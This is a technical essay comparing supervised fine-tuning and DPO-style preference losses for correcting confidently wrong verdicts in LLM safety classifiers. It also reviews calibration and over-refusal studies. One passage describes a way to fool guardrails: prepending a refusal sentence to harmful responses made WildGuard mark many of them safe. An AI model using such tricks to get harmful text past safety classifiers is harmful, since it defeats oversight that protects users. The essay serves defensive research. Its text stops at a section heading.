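# Correcting confident errors in AI safety classifiers: likelihood fine-tuning and preference losses compared

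## Confident errors in safety classifiers and two ways to train on them

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guardrails to screen users' messages before they reach the chatbot, and often to screen the chatbot's answers before they reach users. Most current guardrails, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are themselves language models. Developers train a general-purpose model further on labelled examples, and the resulting guardrail writes its verdict as text. Some wrong verdicts are close calls, but in a confident error the model gives the wrong label a probability near 1.

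Developers who find such errors can train the model on them. Evidence is mixed on the common hypothesis that supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, leaves confident errors in place, while a preference loss such as direct preference optimization (DPO) removes them.

### From prompt to verdict

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the guardrail reads the conversation and predicts a single token (a word or piece of a word) as its verdict. The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Only the label tokens matter for a verdict, so Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the softmax to those tokens alone in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models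 for Reliable Content Moderation*.

With two labels, the result depends on one number. The margin, m, is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one, and

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of zero means even odds. At +2.2 the correct label has a probability of 90 percent, and at −2.2 it has 10 percent. The model's confidence is the probability of the more likely label, whether or not that label is correct.

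Asking how to kill a stuck computer process is harmless, but the word "kill" also appears in dangerous requests. *XSTest* (2023), a collection of prompts for detecting needless refusals, gives "kill a Python process" as an example of such a homonym. If a guardrail flags the request as unsafe at a margin of −7, the correct label gets a probability of about 0.0009, since e^7 is about 1,100. The guardrail is then 99.91 percent confident in the wrong label.

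Researchers use different thresholds for a confident error. Lek and colleagues count wrong verdicts above 90 percent confidence, which means a margin below −2.2. Other work uses 80 percent, or a margin of about −1.4. The process question, with a margin of −7, is far past both thresholds. Its odds against the correct label are 1,100 to one, compared with four to one at 80 percent confidence, so results for milder errors may not hold for errors this severe.

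### Confident errors and unstable cases

An unstable case is an input on which the same model gives the right verdict on some tries and the wrong one on others. A language model can sample its output from its probabilities, and each output sampled this way is called a rollout. At a margin of −7, the guardrail would get the process question right in about one of 1,100 rollouts, and at −0.5, in 38 percent of them. If the operator always takes the likelier label, the guardrail gives the same wrong verdict at both margins.

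Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used rollouts to sort the training examples for *DT-Guard*, a guardrail from Ant Group. They drew three rollouts for each example and called the example mastered if all three were right, unstable if one or two were, and persistently failed if none were. This sorting is coarse, so the persistently failed group can include many mild errors along with the confident ones. At a margin of −1, for example, the correct label still has a probability of 27 percent, but all three rollouts are wrong 39 percent of the time.

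When a guardrail writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict's probability depends on that reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8 percent of verdict scores from one such model, GuardReasoner-VL, were at zero or one. Those scores alone don't show whether the model would reach the same verdict after different reasoning, but it usually did. Resampling the reasoning changed 2.5 percent of verdicts on text and 7.8 percent on images. These rates combine right and wrong verdicts, so the wrong ones may change more often than the rates suggest.

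A classifier can over-refuse, as when it flags the process question, or miss harm by passing a harmful text as safe. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard, a widely used open guardrail, was right 77 percent of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 95 percent of the time. But Llama Guard 3 did worse than WildGuard on benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe texts. *XSTest* treats over-refusal as the lesser problem, a loss of helpfulness that developers may reasonably accept if it makes a model much safer on unsafe prompts. The margin does not reflect this difference in severity, since it only compares the correct label with the wrong one.

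Confidence matters because operators use it to decide which verdicts to check. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence in training because escalation or human review can catch a low-confidence verdict. When Na's own guardrail set aside the least confident half of its cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 percent. The process question would never reach a reviewer, because it was classified with 99.91 percent confidence.

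### Evidence that guardrails are confidently wrong

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guardrails on twelve datasets. On one test set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Such confidence is appropriate if a model is nearly always right, so Liu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Even the best-calibrated model for prompts was off by an average of 14.4 percentage points, and the best for responses was off by 11.4.

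Newer guardrails have the same problem. Across seven benchmarks, Lek and colleagues measured an average gap of 13.8 points for the largest Qwen3Guard. They also scored each model by the average of −log p(correct), which penalizes confident errors heavily. Lower is better, and a guardrail that answered "50 percent" to everything would score 0.69. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69 even though most of its verdicts were right, which is possible only if some of its errors were very confident. If about one verdict in six was wrong, the average margin on the wrong ones would be near −10, so the −7 assumed in the process question is reasonable.

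Part of the cause may be that the verdict depends on a single phrase. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guardrails a tenth at a time and tracked the probability of "unsafe". In conventional guardrails, this probability often jumped from low to near certainty when one suggestive fragment appeared. The word "kill" could easily have this effect.

A classifier can also make confident errors when the model underneath it changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a classifier to detect toxic comments from news sites, freezing it, and then adding artificial noise to its inputs to imitate an update of the underlying language model. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, rather than a model that writes a label as text. Its inputs were embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents text. Without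 noise, the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 85 to 90 percent of the time. With enough noise, it did no better than chance, yet its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72 percent of its misclassifications came at a confidence above 0.8. Confidence can stay high because random noise can push the margin across zero without making it any smaller in size.

The 72 percent figure doesn't match the study's other results. It also reports an accuracy of 51.7 percent, with 38.4 percent of all samples confidently wrong, which implies that closer to 80 percent of errors were confident. The threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of only −1.4. The noise was probably harsher than the study suggests. It equates a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but in the Gaussian version that is the noise in each of 896 coordinates. Together these add up to a vector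 of length 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 30 degrees. The experiment shows that a classifier can collapse while it still looks confident, but the study leaves open how often a real model update causes this.

Errors can also come from the training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Its responses to harmful prompts included 10,651 refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A model can learn from this that refusal wording means safety, whatever else the response contains. To test this, they added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. For 37.7 percent of the harmful responses in the test set, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences, including "The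 capital of France is Paris", did so for only 0.7 percent.

The effect appeared in most of the nine guardrails tested, usually more strongly in the smaller versions of a model. Two guardrails trained on data from Aegis2, a dataset with a wider variety of safe responses, were hardly affected. The refusal sentences changed 5.6 and 4.9 percent of their verdicts, close to the 5.3 and 3.6 percent for the controls. Feng and colleagues also reduced the effect without retraining by switching off a small share of each model's internal components. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts in seven guardrails from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. They did not report margins, so these missed harms may or may not be confident errors.

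### Training on a correct answer or on a pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples of the output it should give. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is cross-entropy:

L = −log p(y⁺ | x),

where x is the input and y⁺ the correct output. For an output of several tokens, the loss adds up this term for each token in turn. On the process question the correct output is "safe", and the loss starts at about 7.0 and approaches zero as the probability of "safe" approaches 1. All that SFT needs is one correct output for each input.

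DPO needs a pair. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for users of its fine-tuning service, asks for a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred one. The loss compares the two:

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here y⁻ is the rejected output, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turned the margin into a probability. p_ref is the probability assigned by the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered an output's probability since then, and the loss falls as the preferred output's fraction grows relative to the rejected output's. β scales that change. OpenAI lets customers choose a value between 0 and 2 and says high values keep the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

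At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the bracket is zero whether the original margin was −7 or −0.1. DPO therefore measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, while cross-entropy measures how far it still is from the correct verdict. This difference determines how strongly each loss pushes the model to correct a wrong verdict.

When a guardrail outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", preference pairs require no extra data collection. If "safe" is correct, the rejected output must be "unsafe", so the pair holds no more information than the label. Pairs can hold more information when a guardrail also writes reasons or categories. In DT-Guard, the rejected outputs are the model's own wrong rollouts, including their reasoning, so the training data contains examples of the mistakes this particular model makes.

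The two methods can also be combined. OpenAI recommends SFT on preferred outputs first and DPO afterwards. It suggests DPO mainly for style and emphasis, such as the tone of a chat message, and does not list correcting a classifier's verdicts as a use.

### Three claims in one

The common view joins three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One possibility is that SFT stalls on confident errors. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) makes nearly the same claim, that errors tend to resist correction where the base model strongly prefers an answer that contradicts the training label. If so, wrong verdicts at a margin of −7 should remain after fine-tuning more often than those at −1, even when training runs long enough to fix the milder errors. There is reason to doubt this, because cross-entropy on a single label applies the strongest correction where the model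 is most confidently wrong. Some of the remaining errors may also be inputs where the label is wrong and the model is right.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives some reason to think that preference losses make these errors worse, contrary to another common view that they correct them. It tested models on factual questions at successive stages of training. SFT narrowed the range of answers, and preference optimization then widened the margins, pushing wrong answers to extreme confidence. However, a modified form of DPO produced up to 35.3 percent fewer high-confidence errors than the standard form, so the details of the loss seem to matter a good deal. The design of DT-Guard also runs against the common view. Liu and colleagues applied SFT to examples the model persistently failed and kept DPO for the unstable ones, because if the model never produces a correct rollout, DPO has no correct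 answer to prefer. This objection applies mainly to longer outputs, since a developer could write in the correct label for a one-word verdict.

The remaining claim, that the loss rather than the data makes the difference, is the hardest to establish. A developer who switches to DPO often also brings in new examples chosen for their difficulty, or runs DPO on a model that has just been through SFT. The refusal-cue results suggest that the data alone may have a large effect, although the guardrails in that comparison also differed in other ways. A fair test would keep the starting model, inputs and labels the same and change only the loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes close to this, training a small Qwen model either by SFT on the correct labels or by DPO on the same labels paired, in the classification tasks, with randomly chosen wrong ones. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while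 DPO made calibration worse. This is evidence against relying on DPO for trustworthy confidence scores, but DPO could still correct more of a model's wrong verdicts while making its overall calibration worse.

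## What each loss does to a single wrong label

Suppose a developer takes the guardrail that flags the process question at a margin of −7 and trains it on that question with the label "safe". How strongly a training step corrects the verdict depends on the slope of the loss at that margin. Every common loss has a short formula for this slope, so we can settle part of the dispute between SFT and DPO by calculation. The calculation assumes that training can change the margin independently, but a real guardrail uses the same weights for all its verdicts, so changing one margin also changes others.

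### The gradient on the margin

Gradient descent changes each weight w of a model in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. If the loss depends on the model only through the margin, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂m) · (∂m/∂w).

How much the margin changes with a weight, ∂m/∂w, depends on the model, not on the loss. The losses differ in ∂L/∂m. The size of this derivative, called the gradient on the margin, measures how strongly the loss pushes the verdict towards the correct label.

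Write p for the probability of the correct label, 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative is

dp/dm = p(1 − p),

which is tiny when p is near 0 or near 1. A small change in the margin barely alters the probability of a label that the model has all but ruled out. A loss can therefore push hard on a confident error only if it is steep enough in p to make up for this.

Cross-entropy keeps a large gradient on a confident error. The derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, and multiplying it by p(1 − p), the derivative of p with respect to the logit, cancels the small p and leaves −(1 − p). At a logit of −7, the gradient's magnitude is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1. Absolute error, 1 − p, has the same slope at every p, so the small factor of p remains. Its gradient has magnitude p(1 − p), which is 0.0009 at the same logit. For squared error, (1 − p)², the magnitude is 2p(1 − p)², or 0.0018.

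*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed a family of losses, (1 − p^q)/q, that approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals absolute error at q = 1. The size of its gradient with respect to the margin is p^q(1 − p). The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is computed directly from the margin. Its gradient has a constant size of 1 until the margin reaches 1, and is zero after that.

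The log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one is m, because both probabilities have the same denominator. The DPO loss on a verdict is therefore −log σ(β(m − m_ref)), where m_ref is the reference model's margin. Its gradient is βσ(−β(m − m_ref)). *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gradient. The table gives all these gradients at three margins, with m_ref = −7 for DPO.

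| Loss | Formula | Gradient on the margin | m = −7 | m = 0 | m = +7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 1 − p | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| Absolute error | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | 0.0009 | 0.25 | 0.0009 |
| Squared error | (1 − p)² | 2p(1 − p)² | 0.0018 | 0.25 | 0.000002 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | (1 − p^q)/q | p^q(1 − p) | 0.0074 | 0.31 | 0.0009 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
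| DPO, β = 0.1 | −log σ(β(m − m_ref)) | βσ(−β(m − m_ref)) | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| DPO, β = 1 | −log σ(β(m − m_ref)) | βσ(−β(m − m_ref)) | 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 |

### Cross-entropy does not stall on confident errors

The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes only when a model is confidently right, so vanishing gradients cannot explain stubborn confident errors, though they are a common explanation. On the process question, the cross-entropy gradient is about 1,100 times as large as that of absolute error and 20 times as large as that of DPO with β = 0.1.

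If the margin m moves at a speed equal to the gradient, then under cross-entropy dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^m), which gives m + e^m = t + constant. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the setting that scales each step. Moving the margin from −7 to 0 would take 8 units of time with cross-entropy. With absolute error it would take about 1,110, nearly all of them while the margin is still close to its starting point.

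Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some linear classifier can fit all the labels, gradient descent with small enough steps ends up with every training example on the correct side, from any starting point. The proof requires a loss whose slope does not vanish at very negative margins. Cross-entropy meets that condition, but absolute error, squared error and generalized cross-entropy do not. So if confident errors survive SFT in a language model, as *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* reports, something other than the loss on the single label must explain them. Training may have been too short, or other examples may pull the shared weights the other way.

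Cross-entropy also concentrates on confident errors within a batch. If 99 examples are right at a margin of +7 and one is wrong at −7, the wrong one supplies 92 percent of the total push. Under DPO it would supply 1 percent at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes this weight as higher when the model's implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. But that reward measures only the change since training began, so a pair counts as wrongly ranked when training has moved it the wrong way, regardless of the model's original verdict. If a developer runs DPO only on hard examples, the choice of data provides the focus that cross-entropy provides by itself.

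Strong pushes on disagreement are harmful when the label is wrong. If someone has mislabelled a dangerous request as "safe" and the guardrail rightly flags it, the margin measured against the label is again −7. No loss that depends only on the margin can tell this from a confident error. Robust losses accept weak correction of real errors as the price of resisting false labels. For absolute error with two labels the reason is a line of algebra. If a fraction η of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss is

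(1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp = η + (1 − 2η)(1 − p).

As long as η is below one half, this is smallest at the same p as without any flipped labels.

Zhang and Sabuncu wrote that absolute error treats every example equally, since its slope in p is constant. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, corrected this by measuring the slope at the logits, where absolute error favours examples on which the model is uncertain. The table shows the same pattern, with 0.25 in the middle and almost nothing at either end. A truncated version of Zhang and Sabuncu's loss is flat wherever p falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.5 for image datasets with ten or more classes. With only two labels, p below 0.5 means a wrong verdict, so at that setting the loss would provide no gradient for any error the guardrail makes.

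### With two labels, cross-entropy is already a preference loss

For a one-word verdict, a preference pair adds no information to the label, and the loss need not differ either. Before DPO, developers trained a separate reward model on pairs of answers. Rafailov and colleagues give its loss as

L = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ),

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Put the two label logits in place of the scores, and the difference is the margin. The loss becomes −log σ(m), and since σ(m) is p, that is −log p. Cross-entropy on the label "safe" is thus identical to a pairwise logistic loss on "safe" over "unsafe" with no reference model. Raising one label lowers the other by the same amount, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

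DPO applies the same function to a shifted and rescaled margin. With β = 1 and a neutral reference (m_ref = 0), it is identical to cross-entropy, so on a single verdict the two methods differ only because of the reference model and β. With the real reference at −7, the model starts with 99.91 percent probability on the wrong label, but DPO with β = 1 gives an initial push of only 0.5, the same as cross-entropy gives when both labels are equally likely.

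The identity holds only if the two labels share all the probability. A language model can also produce other outputs, such as a label with different capitalization or the first word of an apology. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reference model assigns 0.3 to the preferred output, 0.2 to the rejected one and 0.5 to a third. Training could change these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The DPO loss would then be zero because the rejected output has zero probability, even though the preferred output has become less likely. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the preferred output has all the probability.

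This leak matters little for a guardrail that already puts nearly all its probability on its two label words, and an operator who compares only those two logits would not notice it. It matters more if DPO is applied first, to a general-purpose model that has not yet learned the output format.

### When DPO changes the verdict

A falling DPO loss does not mean that the verdict has changed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived how far it must fall. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the wrong label, so that c = −m_ref. The loss on the pair is then

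L = −log σ( β(m + c) ).

The verdict is correct when m is at least 0, or in other words when β(m + c) is at least βc. Since −log σ falls steadily as its argument grows, this happens exactly when

L ≤ −log σ(βc).

Training always starts at a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. For the process question, with c = 7, the required loss depends heavily on β.

| β | Loss at which the verdict changes | Push at the start | Push when the verdict changes |
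|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.0000008 | 1 | 0.000002 |

By the time the verdict changes, the push toward the correct label has lost only a third of its strength with β = 0.1, but 99.8 percent with β = 1. At β = 1, bringing the loss on this question down from 0.69 to 0.1 would leave the margin at −4.7, and the guardrail would still assign 99 percent probability to the wrong label. A developer who looked only at the loss might think the error was nearly corrected.

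Reward accuracy, another common measure, is just as misleading. It is the share of pairs on which the preferred output has gained more, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. If the margin on the process question rises from −7 to −6.9, the pair counts as a success even though the rejected output is still more likely. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer "ranking accuracy", which counts a pair as correct only if the preferred output is the more likely one.

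DPO's push to correct an answer can fade while the model still gets it wrong, which Yuan and colleagues call "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the margin to −1. The model still prefers the wrong answer, but DPO's weight has dropped to 0.12. Cross-entropy's weight at the same margin would be 0.73.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, say a model can become trapped in the same stretch, between the reference margin and zero. "Trapped" is too strong for a single pair, because the gradient weakens but never reaches zero, and no margin in that region minimises the loss. They also write that the gradient is small whenever the reference strongly prefers the wrong answer. This is not true at the start of training, when the weight is one half however wrong the reference is.

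DPO is much slower than cross-entropy at correcting the label. By the same calculation, cross-entropy takes 8 units of time to bring the margin from −7 to 0, while DPO takes 171 with β = 0.1 and about 1,100 with β = 1. Even with the best β, about 0.28, DPO takes 103.

These figures assume plain gradient descent at equal learning rates. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for SFT and one 20 to 40 times smaller for the preference losses, which would widen the gap. But they trained with AdamW, and Chen and colleagues ran DPO with RMSProp. Both optimisers divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a constant factor like the β in front of DPO's gradient. How much of its push a pair keeps, compared with other pairs in the batch, is therefore a better guide than the push's absolute size. By that measure, β = 0.1 is adequate for a margin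 of −7, but β = 1 is not.

How far the DPO loss must fall to correct a wrong label depends on the product βc, so a small β doesn't guarantee an easy correction when c is large. Chen and colleagues concluded that even mild ranking errors in the reference can be nearly impossible for DPO to correct, which is consistent with the few reversals in their training runs. But they studied whole chat responses, whose log-ratios add up over many tokens. At c = 100 and β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to 0.00005 before the ranking flipped. A one-word verdict with c between 7 and 10 is much easier to correct, and their conclusion applies to it only at high β.

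So far the label has been beyond dispute. If raters disagree, training has a finite target. Let α be the share of raters who choose the correct label. Chen and colleagues' formula for a perfectly trained DPO model, rewritten in terms of margins, is

m* = m_ref + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) ).

The reference acts as a prior that the raters' choices have to outweigh. For the process question at β = 1, the ideal model would change its verdict only if more than 99.91 percent of raters chose "safe". At β = 0.1, 67 percent would be enough, and under cross-entropy a bare majority would be. Yang and colleagues derive an equivalent condition from the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that DPO simplifies. They show that the best RLHF model also keeps the wrong preference if the reference is wrong enough.

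The formula also shows how DPO affects confidence. Suppose 90 percent of raters choose "safe". Cross-entropy's ideal margin is 2.2, which means 90 percent confidence. DPO's ideal margin with β = 0.1 is +15, which gives "unsafe" a probability of about three in ten million. With β = 1 it is −4.8, which still gives the wrong label a 99 percent probability. Neither setting reflects how much the raters disagree, which may partly explain why DPO worsened calibration in *Know When You're Wrong*.

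To correct confident errors in DPO, Yuan and colleagues propose Hybrid-DPO, a one-line change that replaces m_ref with zero wherever it is negative. The loss on an initially wrong pair becomes −log σ(βm). For a one-word verdict with two possible labels and β = 1, this is cross-entropy, the loss that DPO is supposed to improve on.

The repair helped on chat data. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the preferred response ended up more likely than the rejected one in 60.4 percent of test pairs, compared with 55.9 percent for standard DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference is right, the repair pushes harder in the wrong direction, a weakness it shares with cross-entropy.

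### Margins after the verdict changes

Once the guardrail is confident in the correct label, DPO pushes harder than cross-entropy. With β = 0.1, the two are equally strong at a margin of about 3.6, where the guardrail is 97 percent sure of the correct label. At +7, DPO's push is 0.020, about 22 times cross-entropy's 0.0009. Moving the margin from 0 to +7 takes cross-entropy about 1,100 units of time and DPO only 274. DPO starts more slowly, but at equal learning rates both losses bring the process question to a margin of about 6 after some 400 units, and DPO is ahead from then on.

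A wider margin might help with inputs that weren't in the guardrail's training data. If rewording the process question can lower its margin by 3, the rewording could flip a verdict at +2 but not one at +7. But a model can widen its margins without becoming more reliable. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles every margin and the effect of every rewording, so the stated confidence changes but no verdict does. Accuracy depends on the direction of the weight vector, not its length.

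Soudry and colleagues showed how training changes both. With a linear classifier and labels that it can fit perfectly, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the direction of the weights slowly approaches that of ŵ.

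This happens because the push shrinks like e^(−m) in the tail of the loss, where margins are large. An example at a margin of 3 therefore gets about 50 times the push of one at 7. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate training and determine the boundary. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial and showed that it fails for heavier tails.

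The weights turn toward the best direction very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, while the distance to that direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold and the distance by about half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes gradient descent late in training as mostly making the weights longer and turning them only a little. The turning can still be useful. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects it to standard bounds under which classifiers with large margins make few errors on new data, and Soudry and colleagues offer it as a reason why accuracy can keep improving after the training errors are gone.

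Nacson and colleagues found that, with the exponential loss, a linear classifier reaches the maximum margin much sooner if the steps keep growing to make up for the vanishing gradient. DPO's stronger late push has a different effect. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses a model in which DPO learns a linear correction v to the reference, starting from v = 0. The reference cancels out of the loss, leaving a logistic regression on v.

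For a linear guardrail, t steps of DPO with β = 0.1 produce a correction in exactly the same direction as t/100 steps of cross-entropy starting from zero, but ten times as long. The wide margins come from this extra length. In the long run both losses lead to the same separator, and a small β does not bring DPO any closer to it.

Deep networks may behave differently. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the result even for linear models, and a fine-tuning run often makes only one pass through the data, far less training than the theorem assumes. DPO's wider margins could therefore help on unseen inputs, but the theory gives little reason to expect that they will.

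There is also some evidence that wide margins do harm. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models with their fully trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers at 95 percent confidence or more were 10 to 35 times as common after training. That training included SFT and other steps, so preference losses account for only part of the rise. The paper's remedy still targets margin growth, by capping DPO's margins according to how uncertain the model is. For a guardrail, the risk is that widening the margin to secure the corrected verdict on the process question also makes new errors on similar questions more confident.

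### IPO, SimPO and ORPO

Several other preference losses change the parts of DPO that cause these problems. Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the reference model but replaces the logistic function with a square. In terms of margins, the loss that Chen and colleagues analyse is

L = ( m − m_ref − 1/(2τ) )²,

where τ is a setting comparable to β. Every pair gets the same target, an increase of 1/(2τ) over its reference margin. If that increase is smaller than c, perfect training leaves the verdict wrong. With τ = 0.1, the process question would move from −7 to −2 and stop there, still 88 percent sure of "unsafe". Correcting it takes a τ below 0.071.

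IPO limits margin growth, since its gradient reverses once a margin overshoots the target. But it aims to raise every margin by the same amount, which suits neither severe nor mild errors well. With τ = 0.05, that amount is 10, so the process question ends at +3 and a mild error that starts at −1 ends at +9. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the increase separately for each example, according to how wrong the reference model is.

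SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, drops the reference model. It divides each output's log-probability by the output's length and demands a minimum lead γ:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻|x) − γ ).

For two labels of one token each, the SimPO loss is −log σ(βm − γ), with a gradient of size βσ(γ − βm). At β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient on the process question is 2.0 at m = −7, 1.5 at m = 0, where the verdict changes, and practically zero at m = +7. Like cross-entropy, SimPO therefore has a large gradient on confident errors, but its gradient approaches zero even sooner once the verdict is correct.

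ORPO, published by Hong, Lee and Thorne in the same year, also works without a reference. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

L = −log p(y⁺|x) − λ log σ( log [ odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x) ] ),

where the odds of an output are p/(1 − p). On longer outputs, ORPO uses the average log-probability per token. With two labels, the odds of the correct one are e^m and those of the wrong one e^(−m), so the preference term becomes −λ log σ(2m). At λ = 0.1, the gradient is 1.2 at −7, 0.6 at 0 and 0.0009 at +7, or cross-entropy with about 20 percent added where the verdict is wrong. If SimPO or ORPO corrects one-word verdicts that SFT had left wrong, a developer should first suspect the learning rate, the length of training or the choice of examples, because the losses themselves are nearly the same.

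## What changes with longer outputs and shared weights

Cross-entropy strongly corrects a wrong label when the label is the whole output and no other example affects its margin. Most guardrails meet neither condition. Many generate reasoning along with the verdict, and all of them use the same weights for every prompt. If confident errors remain after SFT, the cause is probably the added reasoning, the shared weights, or a training setting. A preference loss avoids only some of the resulting problems.

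### One label among hundreds of tokens

Standard SFT averages cross-entropy over all output tokens. If a guardrail writes 300 tokens of reasoning about the process question before a one-token verdict, the verdict gets 1/301 of the loss weight. At a margin of −7, this reduces its gradient magnitude from 0.999 to 0.0033.

That figure overstates the problem, because tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little gradient. As with a one-word label, the push on each correct token is 1 minus its probability, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), so a token at 99 percent probability gets a push of only 0.01. If all 300 reasoning tokens are that predictable, their pushes add up to 3 at most, and the label supplies about a quarter of the total. At 90 percent, they add up to 30, and the label's share drops to 3 percent.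 The factor of 1/301 applies to every token alike, so the Adam optimiser largely cancels it, but the reasoning tokens still compete with the label for the same weights.

Dilution has also appeared in experiments. In *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, Agand (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check financial answers against their source documents. The model writes a one-token verdict followed by about 150 tokens of analysis, so the label had less than 0.7 percent of the loss weight. Validation loss soon fell to a low level, but the model did little better than chance on pairs of cases that differed by one planted error. It had learned to write fluent analysis and approve nearly everything. Agand then counted the label 50 times in the loss, which raised its share of the weight to about 25 percent.

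Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, ran a more direct test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B as a guardrail on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the guardrail catches. Under the standard loss, adding a plain reasoning trace before the verdict lowered F1 in all nine combinations of training and test data, in the worst case from 81.3 to 52.6. They then averaged the loss separately over the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output, and took a weighted sum of these averages. F1 rose in eight of the nine combinations, and in that worst case it rose to 83.3.

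The new loss also rewarded reasoning that agrees with the label. Removing that term from the full design changed F1 by less than four points, so the separate averaging probably explains most of the gain. But F1 counts errors of every severity, so the gain may have come mostly from correcting mild errors.

Other developers have found similar remedies. *HazardAuditor* (2026), on a guardrail that monitors computer-using agents, gives the last 12 tokens of each output four times the weight of the others. In a 300-token output, this would raise their share of the total weight from 4 to 14 percent. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), on vision-language models, makes the reasoning and answer losses independent of length and shifts the emphasis towards the answer during training. *GuardianBench* (2026), on risks in robots' surroundings, applies cross-entropy directly to the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe",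 so other tokens cannot dilute the loss on the verdict. In DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues keep written reasoning for borderline training examples. For clear examples, they more often use short labelled outputs, in which the verdict makes up more of the text.

Dilution can affect DPO too. DPO sums log-probabilities over every token of both outputs, so if the chosen and rejected reasoning differ throughout, the label is one of 301 tokens in each output.

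### Training on text the model would not have written

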